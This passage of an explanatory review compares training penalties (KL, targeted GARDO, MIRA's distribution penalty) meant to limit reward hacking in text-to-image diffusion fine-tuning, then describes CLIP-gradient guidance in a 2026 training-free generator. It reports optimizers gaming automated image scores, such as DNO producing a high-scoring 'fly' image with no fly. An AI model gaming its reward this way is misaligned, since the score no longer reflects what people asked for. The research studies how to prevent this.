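He et al. compared runs with and without the penalty. None of the runs below divides the advantages by their standard deviation; omitting this step helped a little by itself. "Targeted" refers to GARDO, which penalizes only the flagged images, updates the reference model during training and rewards variety.

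| Training | Steps | Score being optimized | HPSv3 | Diversity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original model, written text | 0 | 0.58 | 9.70 | 21.84 |
| No penalty | 600 | 0.92 | 8.32 | 19.37 |
| KL penalty on all images | 600 | 0.86 | 9.89 | 21.32 |
| Targeted | 600 | 0.92 | 9.75 | 21.60 |
| Targeted | 1,400 | 0.96 | 9.51 | 21.03 |
| Original model, GenEval | 0 | 0.63 | 9.70 | 21.84 |
| No penalty | 2,000 | 0.94 | 6.91 | 15.91 |
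| KL penalty on all images | 2,000 | 0.81 | 10.17 | 21.73 |
| Targeted | 2,000 | 0.95 | 9.27 | 24.95 |

With the ordinary KL penalty, the HPSv3 score ended slightly above the original model's, but the optimized score rose less. This comparison matches runs by number of steps, not by score. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026) compares runs that had reached similar scores and finds similar reward hacking with and without the penalty. This suggests that the penalty mostly slows optimization, and that stopping earlier could give much the same result. *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* likewise reports that KL limits delay reward hacking. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) objects to early stopping because it leaves the cause of reward hacking in place.

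The targeted penalty seems to do more than slow training. After 1,400 steps, the run with this penalty had higher text and HPSv3 scores than the run without a penalty. But HPSv3 may share errors with the judges that flagged the images, so human ratings would be stronger evidence.

A penalty on the starting noise worked less well. Like VQGAN+CLIP's penalty on the latent code, it limits what the optimizer can change, here by keeping the noise close to what random sampling would produce. *MIRA* (Zhai, Singh and colleagues, 2025) shows that this isn't enough, because a tiny change in the noise can lead to a very different image. Given the prompt "generate an image of a fly" and an aesthetic score to maximize, an earlier method named DNO produced a high-scoring picture without a fly.

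Zhai and colleagues penalize an estimate of how far the distribution of images has moved. When 100 people compared their method's results with DNO's on Stable Diffusion 1.5, their method won 80 percent of the comparisons. It won 56 percent on SDXL, a larger model, and 63 percent against ReNO on a fast version of SDXL. The smaller lead on SDXL might mean a better generator needs the penalty less, but the prompts and the judge were also different.

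They also compared their gradient method with generating 50 random images and keeping the one with the best aesthetic score. Given the same amount of time, GPT-4o preferred the gradient method's image in 24 of 45 cases, so by its judgment the two did about equally well. When the goal was a dark image, which random sampling rarely produces, the gradient method won 36 of 45.

### CLIP gradients in 2026

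CLIP's gradient is still useful when the generator has learned nothing about text. *Efficient and Training-Free Single-Image Diffusion Models* (Qiu, Kutulakos and Lindell, June 2026) describes such a generator, which has no trained diffusion network. To remove noise from a small patch, it averages all the patches in a single reference image, giving the most similar ones the most weight. It can rearrange a photograph in seconds, but it can't use classifier-free guidance because it has no captions to learn from.

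To repaint the photograph in the style of Monet, Qiu and colleagues therefore use CLIP's ViT-B/32, the smaller of the two models compared in the Dream Fields tests. The program first adds noise in a way that preserves the layout. At each denoising step, it scores altered copies of the denoised estimate against about a dozen wordings of the prompt, such as "a photo of" followed by the style. The alterations include flips, colour changes and crops. The crops keep 85 or 95 percent of the image size, far more than most of the notebooks' cutouts, which makes sense when the layout is already settled.

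The program doesn't use the raw gradient $g$. It keeps only the fraction $f$ of pixels where the gradient is largest, marked by a mask $m$, and rescales what remains:

$$g\leftarrow\|\hat x_t\odot m\|\,\frac{g\odot m}{\|g\odot m\|}$$

The gradient then has the same overall size as the image in that region, however steep or flat CLIP's score is. Disco Diffusion's clamp only set an upper limit, whereas this rule also enlarges weak gradients. The next guided estimate combines the new one with the previous one:

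$$\hat x_t^{\text{CLIP}}=\gamma g+0.1\,\hat x_t+0.9\,\hat x_{t+1}^{\text{CLIP}}$$

The large weight on the previous guided estimate keeps the denoiser from undoing the new style, and $\gamma$ shrinks along with the noise. As printed, the formula adds the gradient of a distance, so a minus sign seems to be missing, as in the Blended Diffusion paper. In the sample pictures, starting from more noise leaves fewer specks caused by CLIP, but the output follows the original photograph slightly less closely.

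The 2021 method also survives as a historical demonstration in *CLIP-Guided Diffusion*, a web program on Hugging Face's site. The program starts from pure noise and steers the image towards the user's words at each step. Its makers describe it as an attempt to keep the method alive in the spirit of Crowson's notebooks.
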